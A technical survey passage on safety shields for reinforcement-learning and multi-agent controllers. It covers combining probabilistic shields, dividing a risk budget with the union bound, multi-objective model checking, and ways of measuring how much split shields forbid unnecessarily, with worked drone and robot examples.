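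The tests used panels of four agents prompted to emphasize different values. On the medical questions, VACS answered 85.4% correctly, compared with 78.5% for a baseline that used only shields. On the cybersecurity scenarios, VACS scored 90.0% and the baseline 82.0%, although the paper's text gives the gain as 3 points. The table shows how removing parts of the system affected results on the mathematics problems.

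| Configuration | Correct answers | Logical inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Without shields | 95.0% | 14.7% |
| With shields, but a majority vote to combine answers | 90.5% | 2.0% |

The shields made the reasoning more consistent without changing accuracy. The last row suggests that the panel could be inconsistent even when its agents were consistent, perhaps because the shields do not cover the vote that combines their answers. In a separate stress test, VACS blocked or replaced unsafe actions in 96.8% of adversarial cases, while voting without shields failed in 31.4%. In the remaining 3.2%, the rules or the verifier must have missed something that the testers considered unsafe.

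## Combining probabilistic shields and dividing a risk budget

Many systems can't meet a safety requirement with certainty. A drone in gusty wind always has some chance of hitting a building, so a shield that blocks every action with any such chance would keep it on the ground. Engineers may instead tolerate a small total probability of violation, such as 0.06 per flight. If there are several requirements or agents, they divide this risk budget among the component shields. Intersecting the shields and checking that an action always remains is enough for absolute safety, but a combination of probabilistic shields can pass that check and still exceed the total budget.

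### Scoring actions by risk

The model is now a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to its possible successors with given probabilities. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, score an action by the lowest probability of violation that any policy can still achieve after it. Their δ-shield allows an action $a$ in state $s$ if

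$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(s,a'),$$

where $\mathrm{val}$ is the score and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.04. Like the online shield in the section on conflicts, it always allows the safest action. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed limit on risk instead and, if no action meets it, allows only actions close to the safest.

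In tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, δ-shields led to better policies with fewer violations. But they don't limit the total risk, because each score is calculated as if the controller will act as safely as possible from the next step on. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a controller passes two junctions and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. At each junction it can take a safe route or one that adds another 10% risk.

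| First junction | Second junction | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.1 |
| risky | safe | 0.19 |
| safe | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

A δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the risky route at the first junction because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1, and it allows the risky route at the second junction for the same reason. A controller that takes both risky routes exceeds a limit of 0.2, but the shield never intervenes.

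### Why scores for separate requirements do not combine

This problem is worse with several requirements. The drone at the ridge, for example, must either climb through the airspace limit or descend into the terrain.

| Action at the ridge | Risk of breaking the airspace limit | Risk of hitting the terrain | Risk of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| descend | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lowest value in the column | 0 | 0 | 1 |

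Before the ridge, "enter" therefore scores 0 for each requirement, so both shields allow it, even though entering makes a violation certain. The two zeros come from different policies, and the drone can follow only one.

No formula can recover the joint risk from the two scores alone, because "wait" and "enter" both score 0 for both requirements, but only "wait" has a joint risk of 0.

Limits on expected cost have the same weakness. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, allow an action if some policy can keep the expected future cost within the remaining budget. They prove that every feasible state has such an action, namely the one with the lowest expected cost. They also extend the method to several costs by giving each its own budget. But the action that minimizes one cost may be the worst for another, so the proof doesn't show that the sets of actions allowed under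 each budget have an action in common.

### The union bound

Let $V_i$ be the event that a run violates requirement $i$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$P_\pi(V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_n) \le P_\pi(V_1) + \dots + P_\pi(V_n).$$

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace one limit on the total risk with a separate limit for each constraint. The violations don't have to be independent, but every term must refer to the same policy. At the ridge, the drone's two scores add up to 0 because they refer to different policies, while the two risks under any single policy add up to 1.

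Component shields can meet this condition if each shield $i$ ensures that every policy using only its allowed actions violates requirement $i$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$, and if the intersection of the shields' lists of allowed actions is never empty in a reachable state. A controller that chooses from the intersection complies with every shield, so all the bounds hold for its policy and the total risk is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$. δ-shields provide no such bounds to add. Shields that replace actions can also lose their bounds if one substitutes an action that another would have blocked.

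Suppose a delivery drone has three requirements and a total risk budget of 0.06. For each requirement, the second column below gives the lowest risk the drone could achieve if that requirement were the only one.

| Requirement | Lowest risk on its own | Equal share | Unequal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid buildings | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| keep a battery reserve | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| stay below the airspace limit | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

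The equal split fails because no policy can reduce the risk of hitting a building to 0.020. The unequal split sets each limit at or above its minimum value, but it works only if a single policy can meet all three limits. The building limit equals its minimum, so the drone must always take the safest action for that requirement. If that action uses too much battery, the unequal split fails as well.

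### When the bound is loose

The true risk lies between the largest individual risk and the sum. Suppose each of three requirements has a violation probability of 0.02, so the sum gives a bound of 0.06. If the same gust of wind causes all three violations, the true risk is 0.02, a third of the bound. If the violations are independent, it is $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 0.0588$, almost equal to the bound. The bound is therefore loose mainly when violations tend to coincide.

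The union bound is commonly loose in practice because one disturbance often affects several requirements. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), the bound is loose because the same random noise drives all the constraints in the test problems. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) derives a tighter limit by estimating the joint risk from data instead of adding up separate estimates.

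Even small risks at each step use up a budget quickly. If each step has an independent risk of 0.001, the risk over 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The union bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Keeping the total risk below 0.06 with equal shares limits each step's risk to 0.00006.

If a run has no fixed end, the shares of the risk budget must shrink over time. *RECREG* (2026) combines a task policy with a safe backup policy. It proves that the total risk stays within the budget if the shares for all steps add up to at most the budget and the backup policy is safe enough at the start. For example, the first step could get half of the 0.06 budget, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth step's share would be below 0.00006, so the controller would soon have to rely almost entirely on the backup policy.

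### Moving risk to where it is needed

Fixed shares are the simplest way to divide a risk budget, but each share becomes tiny when there are many. The ten robots in the first section have 45 pairs that could collide, so an equal split of a 0.06 budget gives each pair about 0.0013. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) divides the budget among both constraints and time steps. Over 1,000 steps, each of the 45 pairs would get about one in a million per step.

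A program can instead adjust the shares. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits risk allocation to Ono and Williams, who proposed it in 2008. Their iterative method finds a plan for the current shares, then compares each constraint's share with the plan's actual risk of violating that constraint. It lowers the shares that the plan doesn't fully use, gives the difference to the constraints that limit the plan, and computes a new plan. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) applies this method to systems where the controller also shapes the uncertainty. Its algorithm stops when the actual risks are close to the allocated ones.

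*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) points out that the method needs a first plan that satisfies every individual limit. The delivery drone has no such plan with equal shares. The paper therefore moves risk from constraints with slack to those that the current plan violates. If the drone's current plan has the minimum risks in the table, the battery and airspace requirements have 0.008 and 0.012 to spare, and the total of 0.020 covers the 0.015 that the building requirement lacks.

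These methods can measure how much of each share of the risk budget is unused because they compute one particular plan. A shield has to bound the risk for every controller that complies with it, and some of those controllers would use the entire share. Applying these methods to shields would require moving risk between the shields, recomputing them, and checking after each round that they still have allowed actions in common.

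Agents can also share a risk budget. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, plan collision-free paths for several robots on a map with a learned risk for each edge. One of their rules for the initial allocation gives each robot a share of the budget proportional to the risk of its preferred path. If the preferred paths of three robots have risks of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and the budget is 0.05, the robots get 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005.

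When a robot can't find a path within its share of the risk budget, the planner can reallocate risk in two ways. One takes risk from robots that can spare it. The other sets a penalty for risk, lets each robot weigh a shorter path against that penalty, and adjusts the penalty until the total risk fits the budget. The planner succeeded more often than the baselines, and a larger budget gave shorter paths. But the planner adds up learned risk estimates along each path, so the budget limits the true probability of an accident only as far as those estimates are accurate. It also produces a plan for each robot rather than a shield.

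### Solving the joint problem

If only the total risk matters, there's no need to divide the budget. A program can treat a violation of any requirement as the same bad event and compute the lowest probability of that event in the joint model. At the ridge, this correctly gives 1.

Setting a separate limit for each requirement calls for multi-objective model checking. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a method for determining whether a single policy can meet all the limits at once, and for producing one if it exists. The method first turns every requirement into a question about reaching certain states of a product model. It then solves a linear program whose variables are, roughly, how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. These variables all describe the same policy, which was not true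 of the separate scores.

One of their examples has two goals and three actions.

| Choice | Probability of reaching goal 1 | Probability of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| action 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| action 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| action 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise action 2 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

The best values for the separate goals are 0.6 and 0.8, but no policy achieves both. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, no single action meets both, but the random mixture in the last row does. A shield that gives the controller a list of allowed actions can't enforce that mixture, because it doesn't control how often the controller picks each action.

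The set of best trade-offs is called the Pareto curve. It can have too many corners to list, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it in time polynomial in the size of the model. But that model is the product of the system with all the requirements' automata, so it grows in the way that splitting was meant to avoid. If the joint model is small enough to build, the approximation is still a useful check on a proposed division of the budget.

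### Tracking the budget at run time

A fixed division wastes risk when a danger never materializes. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attach the remaining budget $y$ to the current state. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses a new budget $y'(s')$ for every possible successor $s'$, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, y'(s') \le y \quad\text{and}\quad y'(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

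where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, or a safe upper estimate of it. If the agent randomizes between actions, the first condition applies to the average over them.

Suppose the drone has a risk budget of 0.06 and is about to cross a river. It will find calm air with probability 0.9, where the lowest achievable risk is 0, and gusts with probability 0.1, where the lowest achievable risk is 0.2. It could assign a budget of 0.04 to calm air and 0.24 to gusts, because $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.24 = 0.06$. The budget may rise after a bad outcome as long as it falls enough after a good one to keep the expected budget within the original 0.06.

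The probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed the initial budget, because the expected budget never increases and an unsafe state, whose $\beta$ is 1, always has a budget of 1. Subtracting what the agent has already used wouldn't give this guarantee. Brahmanage and Kumar note that tracking the exact remaining cost works in deterministic systems but not in random ones.

The shield needs correct transition probabilities, which engineers often have to estimate. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute an interval for each probability from samples and assume the worst values inside these intervals. The union bound applies here too, so for all 1,000 intervals in a model to be correct with 95% confidence, each may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.00005. In their tests, shields based on simple estimates often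 exceeded the permitted risk when samples were scarce, while the robust shields stayed within it. With too few samples, no robust shield existed. *ProSh* (2025), which attaches a budget for expected cost to each state, works without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate.

These shields all track a single budget. An extension to two requirements could track one budget for each, but checking each budget against its own $\beta$ wouldn't be enough. At the ridge, both values of $\beta$ are 0, yet any policy's two risks add up to at least 1. The program would have to check that one policy can meet both budgets, which again requires the Pareto curve and the joint model.

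### Why no probabilistic shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Even for one requirement, probabilistic shields can't have all the advantages of the most permissive shield. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history and the controller's proposed choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to execute. A safe shield keeps the total risk within the limit for every controller. A fully permissive shield never changes the choices of a controller that is already safe.

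Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can enforce the limit without blocking a safe controller. For a limit of 0.5, the proof uses the example from the first section, in which the system moves left or right with equal probability and a controller may take the risky action on one side but not on both. Even a shield that remembers the whole run can't enforce this without blocking a safe controller, because a run that goes left gives no information about what the controller would have done on the right. For other limits, they add random steps before this move.

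This theorem is consistent with the result by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits every safe policy, because their agent must also output how it divides its risk budget. To take the risk on the left, the agent assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and the shield can then enforce that division. A finished controller that outputs only actions doesn't specify a division, so the theorem still applies to it.

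### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues offer two shields that each keep one of the guarantees and weaken the other. The optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every branch the run didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the observed path:

$$\mathrm{risk}(h) = \sum_k P(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

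Here $P(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to step $k$, $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk in the state at that step, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk after the controller's choice $d_k$. The shield allows the choice if this sum is at most the limit minus $V_{\min}$ in the initial state. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on all other branches, so it allows a risky choice only after the controller has been cautious enough to offset that assumed risk.

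In the two-junction example with a limit of 0.2, a controller that tosses a coin at the first junction raises the lowest achievable risk by 0.045, from 0.1 to 0.145. The optimistic shield allows an increase of up to 0.1, so it permits the coin toss. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and requires the controller to reduce it by 0.071. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield forces the safe route. That lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, and the controller can then choose freely at the second junction.

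The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it may let an unsafe one exceed the limit. In the left-right example, it allows the risky action on both sides, which makes disaster certain. The pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks the risky action on both sides, even though allowing it on one side would be acceptable.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the left-right example, one saturated shield lets the controller take the risky action with probability at most 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Another sets both limits to 0.5. Each shield divides the risk budget in a fixed way between branches of the same run, and none is better than all the others.

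No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, but Heck and colleagues approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through choices from a log, adding each one if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows is still within the limit. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice may use up risk that could have gone to a useful one later. The shield can also learn from the agent's own choices, but it must update only between episodes. If it updated mid-run, it could approve a risky action on the left in a run that went left and another on the right in a run that went right, even if allowing both would exceed the limit.

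### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for a controller that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each cell gives the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the resulting risk. The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk, instead of their ratio.

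| Task | Limit | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 2%, 0 | 2%, 0 | 20%, 0.100 |
| Power management | 0.05 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 85%, 0.050 |
| Smaller drone task | 0.2 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 66%, 0.200 |
| Larger drone task | 0.05 | 16%, 0 | 16%, 0 | 26%, 0.050 |

The additive δ-shield often behaved like the classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk, or like no shield at all. In these cases, the shields built from logs used nearly the whole risk budget without exceeding it. The shields that learned during operation were only slightly stricter. The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield, and the pessimistic one was too conservative to be useful.

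Most of the shields needed about 40,000 steps of construction data to approach their best performance. In the smaller drone task, the log-based shield was no more permissive than the classical one for a controller that acted at random, even with a limit of 0.2, probably because random controllers rarely repeat a history. A version that ignores history allowed 81% of the random controller's choices, compared with 72%.

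### What is proved for several requirements or agents

Heck and colleagues' framework lets an engineer intersect two safe shields for the same requirement. Both shields always allow the safest actions, so their intersection is never empty, and it is at least as strict as either shield. Merging the shields, so that an action is allowed if either shield allows it, can break the risk limit. If the shields are for different requirements, the safest actions may differ, so the intersection can be empty.

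The union bound and multi-objective model checking are also proved for several requirements. The union bound needs a bound for each requirement under the executed policy, and multi-objective model checking needs the joint model. But the shields of Jansen and colleagues, Heck and colleagues, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are proved for a single requirement. Combining separately computed shields with the union bound, as described above, extrapolates from those theorems. It is sound if the shields bound the risk of every complying policy and never conflict, and an engineer has to check both conditions.

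There is less evidence for systems with several agents. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) gives local filters to agents with uncertain dynamics and derives a guarantee on the probability of safety. In its collision tests, averaged over ten runs, violations fell as the filters became more risk-averse but rose with the number of agents. Yang and Yoshida don't divide a risk budget among their local shields. Their tool bounds the probability of an unsafe state only for the finished system, by checking the joint model.

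Brorholt and colleagues' ordered obligations could probably be given risk budgets too. If each of the ten units in the chemical plant breaks its obligation with probability at most 0.001 as long as the units before it keep theirs, the total risk is at most 0.01, because in any run with a violation some unit is the first to break its obligation. Each unit's bound must hold however the other units behave while the earlier obligations hold. A bound based on the suppliers' average behaviour wouldn't be enough, because their policies may change as they learn.

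## Measuring what a split shield forbids unnecessarily

Two split shields can give the same safety guarantee and still differ greatly in how much they forbid. The loss from a split is the behaviour that the monolithic shield allows but the component shields together forbid. It doesn't include safe actions that the monolithic shield blocks because the model is too coarse.

The loss can matter even if the controller would seldom choose the forbidden actions. Bernet and colleagues point out that a controller with more options can take another action when a fault temporarily rules out its first choice. A permissive strategy also gives engineers more room to refine it later.

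### Comparing runs and winning regions

Bernet and colleagues compare strategies by the runs they allow. Write $\mathrm{Beh}(s, \nabla)$ for the set of runs that start in state $s$ and follow the shield $\nabla$, and let this set be empty if $\nabla$ can't guarantee safety from $s$. Then $\nabla_1$ is at least as permissive as $\nabla_2$ if

$$\mathrm{Beh}(s, \nabla_2) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(s, \nabla_1) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

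For a safety requirement, the monolithic shield is at least as permissive as every split shield. To check whether a split shield forbids more than the monolithic one from a given initial state, a program explores the states reachable under the split shield and compares the actions that the two shields allow in each. If the allowed actions always match, both shields allow the same runs.

This test is exact, but it gives only a yes or a no. A split that blocks one useless action and a split that blocks half of all safe actions both fail it. Inclusion also often fails to rank two splits. For example, when two agents must not both move, it cannot rank the two ways to assign the right of way.

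The size of the winning region is a numerical alternative. It is the number of states from which a shield can keep the system safe forever, so it would show the loss of the cell near the doorway that the room-by-room algorithm of Sheng and colleagues excluded. But it can't show the loss from splitting a joint shield by agent. If all agents observe the full state, the winning region stays the same size even if the split leaves each agent only one action in every state.

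### When only one agent may act

Suppose $n$ agents share a power supply that can run only one of them at a time. Each agent can act or wait. The $n+1$ safe joint actions are the one in which every agent waits and the $n$ in which exactly one agent acts.

If the sets of two agents both contain "act", the Cartesian set also contains joint actions in which both of them act. So at most one agent's set can contain "act", and every other agent can only wait. The Cartesian set then has at most two joint actions, and the split keeps at most

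$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

of the safe ones. Two agents keep two of three, and ten agents keep 2 of 11. The table applies several measures to the ten agents when agent 1 has the right of way.

| Measure | Monolithic shield | Split shield |
|---|---|---|
| States in the winning region | all | all |
| Allowed joint actions | 11 | 2 |
| Share of all 1,024 joint actions that the shield blocks | 98.9% | 99.8% |
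| Average share of an agent's actions left in its mask | no separate masks | 55% |
| Share of attempts blocked, if one agent picked at random tries to act | 0% | 90% |

Every row describes the same split, but the apparent loss ranges from zero to severe. The loss is hard to see in the third row because almost all joint actions are unsafe anyway. The 55% is an average over agent 1, which keeps both of its actions, and nine agents that each keep one of two.

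A looser rule doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. If up to four of the ten agents may act at once, there are 386 safe joint actions, and a Cartesian set can contain at most 16 of them, or about 4%. If up to nine may act, it can contain 512 of 1,023, or about half.

Counting the allowed joint actions in a single state also doesn't reflect turn-taking. If the agents share a clock, the split can let a different agent act at each step. The shield still allows only 2 of 11 joint actions at each step, but every agent can act once every ten steps. That may be fine for charging batteries but useless for an agent that has to act immediately.

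### Why the published averages fell so little

Melcer and colleagues measured how many joint actions each shield state allowed on average, before and after splitting the shield. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions.

| Task | Centralized shield | Independent shields | Safe joint actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maps | 23.30 | 22.07 | 5.3% |
| Particles with momentum | 21.67 | 20.81 | 4.0% |

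The loss is far smaller than in the power supply example because two agents on a map rarely compete for the same space. Melcer and colleagues explain that a centralized shield is usually already Cartesian where no agent needs the right of way, so the splitting algorithm has nothing to remove there. Their independent shields are stricter than the centralized one mainly when the agents are close together. The same results look less favourable when measured by blocked joint actions, which rose from 1.70 to 2.93 per state on the grid maps, or by 72%.

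An average over states depends heavily on which states it includes. Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable states before counting, but an average over the remaining states still gives states that agents almost never visit the same weight as states they visit constantly.

In a small example, two robots move on an open floor of 10 × 10 cells. Each can stay or move one cell in any of four directions, and they must not collide or swap places. The table compares the monolithic shield with the largest Cartesian set for each relative position. The comparison ignores walls.

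| Position of the other robot | Relative positions | Monolithic shield | Largest Cartesian set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjacent | 4 | 22 | 16 | 27% |
| diagonally adjacent | 4 | 23 | 16 | 30% |
| two cells away in a straight line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 17% |
| anywhere else | 348 | 25 | 25 | 0% |

The loss averages about 0.8% over all 360 relative positions, but about 25% over the 12 close positions. Robots that spend half their time squeezing past each other at a loading bay would therefore lose about 12% with the same shield.

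A stricter shield can even have a higher average. A shield that keeps the robots at least three cells apart never lets them reach the 12 close positions, which have the fewest options. If each average covers only the states reachable under its shield, leaving out these positions raises the stricter shield's average. Both averages should therefore cover all states in the monolithic winning region, with a count of zero wherever the split shield can't guarantee safety.

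### Mask sizes and penalties

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines each agent's permissiveness in a state as the number of actions in its mask divided by the number available to it. An agent can compute this ratio while it runs, without a monolithic shield for comparison. But according to the paper, a large mask may contain many low-value actions and still exclude the best coordinated one. In the two-agent example, both splits leave one agent two actions and the other agent one, so they have the same mask sizes and number of joint actions. If the team's reward is highest when agent 1 moves and agent 2 stays, only one split allows that joint action.

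Penalties let an engineer give important actions more weight. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) assigns a penalty to blocking each action in each state and looks for the safe rule with the lowest total penalty. In one example, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average. Each blocked move has a penalty of 1, and the best rule that doesn't use randomness blocks only one move. If the limit rises to 16 moves, the rule can allow every move, and the total penalty falls to 0.

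A static penalty is the sum over all states, including those the system never visits. A dynamic penalty is the expected sum along a run under the worst combination of controller and environment, so unreachable states don't count. Finding the rule with the lowest penalty is NP-hard in both cases, but calculating the penalty of a finished shield is much easier. Dräger and colleagues stress that penalties are mainly for comparing rules and need not have any meaning by themselves.

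A shield that runs forever can accumulate an infinite total penalty. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead use the long-run average penalty per step. They prove that a most permissive strategy by this measure always exists for parity games that the controller can win, whereas a strategy that includes all others may not exist. However, a long-run average ignores anything the shield blocks only during start-up.

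Penalties can also favour the stricter of two shields. Suppose a robot decides once whether to enter a workshop, where it will pass three machines that it must not touch. One shield blocks "enter" and has a penalty of 1. The other lets the robot in and blocks "touch" at each machine, so it has a penalty of 3. Yet the second shield allows every run that the first allows, and more. The engineer can correct this by setting the penalty for blocking "enter" above 3.

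The loss from blocking an action can depend on which other actions the shield blocks. Closing one of two exits may be harmless, but closing both traps the robot. In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, Alechina, Logan and Perelli attach costs to sets of prohibited actions, and these costs can represent such cases.

### Counting interventions

When a shield replaces actions, its interventions can be counted. Bharadwaj, Bloem and Dimitrova (2019), in *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems*, synthesize shields that minimize the cost of interventions. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, lists two ways to set this cost. One is to count interventions, and the other is to assign different costs to different agents, so that delaying an ambulance can cost more than delaying a street sweeper.

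The total number of interventions may not show whether they are divided fairly among the agents. A fixed right of way may cause no more interventions than a rotating one, but the same agent bears all of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also synthesize fair shields, which avoid interfering with the same agent repeatedly. *Shield Synthesis* considers two other aspects of interference: how far the shield's output deviates from the original output and how soon the shield hands back control.

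The frequency of interventions also depends on the controller. In the power supply example, if all ten agents decide by coin toss, the monolithic shield intervenes in 98.9% of steps and the split shield in 99.8%. If the agents have learned that only one of them, picked at random, should try to act, the figures are 0% and 90%. A controller trained with the split shield may have stopped proposing the blocked actions, and would then trigger few interventions even if the shield forbids many actions. With masks, interventions can be counted only if the software records which action the policy would have preferred without the mask.

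Because many interventions are necessary, a useful measure is the share of steps in which the split shield blocks a joint action that the monolithic shield would have allowed. To measure this, both shields have to check the same proposed actions.

### Return after training

Return, the total reward that the agents collect, shows whether the lost actions were useful. It also takes the most computation to measure. Melcer and colleagues trained 240 agents for the grid maps, at about five minutes each, and did about 360 runs of roughly eight hours each for the momentum task, counting every combination of shield, observations and starting positions. They suggest developing measures of permissiveness that don't require training agents over thousands of episodes.

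Returns also vary by chance. On the Pentagon map with fixed starts, the average return with independent shields was 7 points lower than with the centralized shield, but it had a standard error of 5.8 over ten runs. Reducing that error to 1.5 would take about 150 runs.

Even a reliable difference in return doesn't measure permissiveness directly, because a restriction can make learning easier, as it may have done in the momentum task. Another learning algorithm or reward might reverse the result. The comparison should also keep the learning method fixed. For example, the paper on contract-based shields uses a centralized policy with a joint shield as its upper reference, so the gap reflects both the stricter shields and the difficulty of having agents learn separately.

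### A measuring procedure

These measures work best in combination, starting with those that need the least computation.

1. Build a reduced instance for which a monolithic shield is feasible, as Brorholt and colleagues did when they shortened the largest gap in their platoon. Keep the actions, the requirement and the places where agents compete. A smaller warehouse without its narrow aisle would hide the loss.
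2. Compute both shields from the same model and compare their allowed joint actions in every state of the monolithic winning region. If the split shield allows an action that the monolithic shield blocks, something is wrong with a model or a component shield.
3. List the states with the largest losses. They often point to a particular cause, such as a doorway where one agent always has to wait.
4. Run a controller under the monolithic shield and record the share of steps $d(s)$ that it spends in each state. Then calculate the weighted loss

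$$L = \sum_s d(s)\left(1 - \frac{|\nabla_{\text{split}}(s)|}{|\nabla^*(s)|}\right).$$

5. Take a good policy trained under the monolithic shield and count how often the split shield would block its joint actions.
6. If the loss still looks important, train agents with each shield, using the same algorithm and number of runs, and compare their returns.

The visits in step 4 have to come from runs under the monolithic shield, because under the split shield the controller never enters the states that the split has closed off, and their weight would be zero. If the two robots on the open floor spend 10% of their steps in the 12 close positions, divided evenly among them, the weighted loss is about 2.5%.

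Step 5 needs no additional training and can detect a missing coordinated action that the counts don't show. But a high number of blocked actions doesn't prove a loss of reward, because another policy may earn as much reward within the split shield.

Repeating the measurements on two or three sizes helps, because a small instance can be misleading. With a shared power supply, the loss is one third for two agents but 82% for ten. If traffic becomes denser as the fleet grows, agents will also spend more of their time in the contested states.

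### When no monolithic shield is available

Even the reduced instance may have to be very small. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes synthesis at design time as computationally prohibitive because it must account for every possible behaviour of every agent. An engineer can still bound the loss for the full system.

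An upper bound comes from shields that are too generous. Suppose a program computes the most permissive collision shield for every pair of robots, leaving out all the others. If robots affect one another only by colliding, every joint action that the unknown monolithic shield allows is on all of these pairwise lists. Writing $\nabla_\cap$ for their intersection gives

$$\nabla_{\text{split}}(s) \subseteq \nabla^*(s) \subseteq \nabla_\cap(s).$$

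If the split shield allows 90 of the 100 joint actions in $\nabla_\cap(s)$, it unnecessarily forbids at most 10% of them in that state. A large gap is inconclusive, because the pairwise shields may allow joint actions that trap a robot between two others. For large fleets, the program can sample states from a log and joint actions within each state instead of counting them all.

For a joint action that the split shield blocked, the program examines every successor the model permits. If the robots can stop safely from each successor and then stand still forever, the action was safe and the block was unnecessary. An action that fails this test may still be safe, because the robots might have had another way to stay safe. The share of blocked actions that pass is therefore a lower bound on the share that were blocked unnecessarily.

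Comparing the split shield with no shield is less informative. The difference in return includes any return lost by avoiding real accidents, and unshielded agents may get higher returns because they take risks. Raju and colleagues instead limit how far each agent may deviate from its intended behaviour. An engineer can state and check this limit without a monolithic shield, but it only caps the disruption each agent has to tolerate and does not measure how much of that disruption a better split could avoid.
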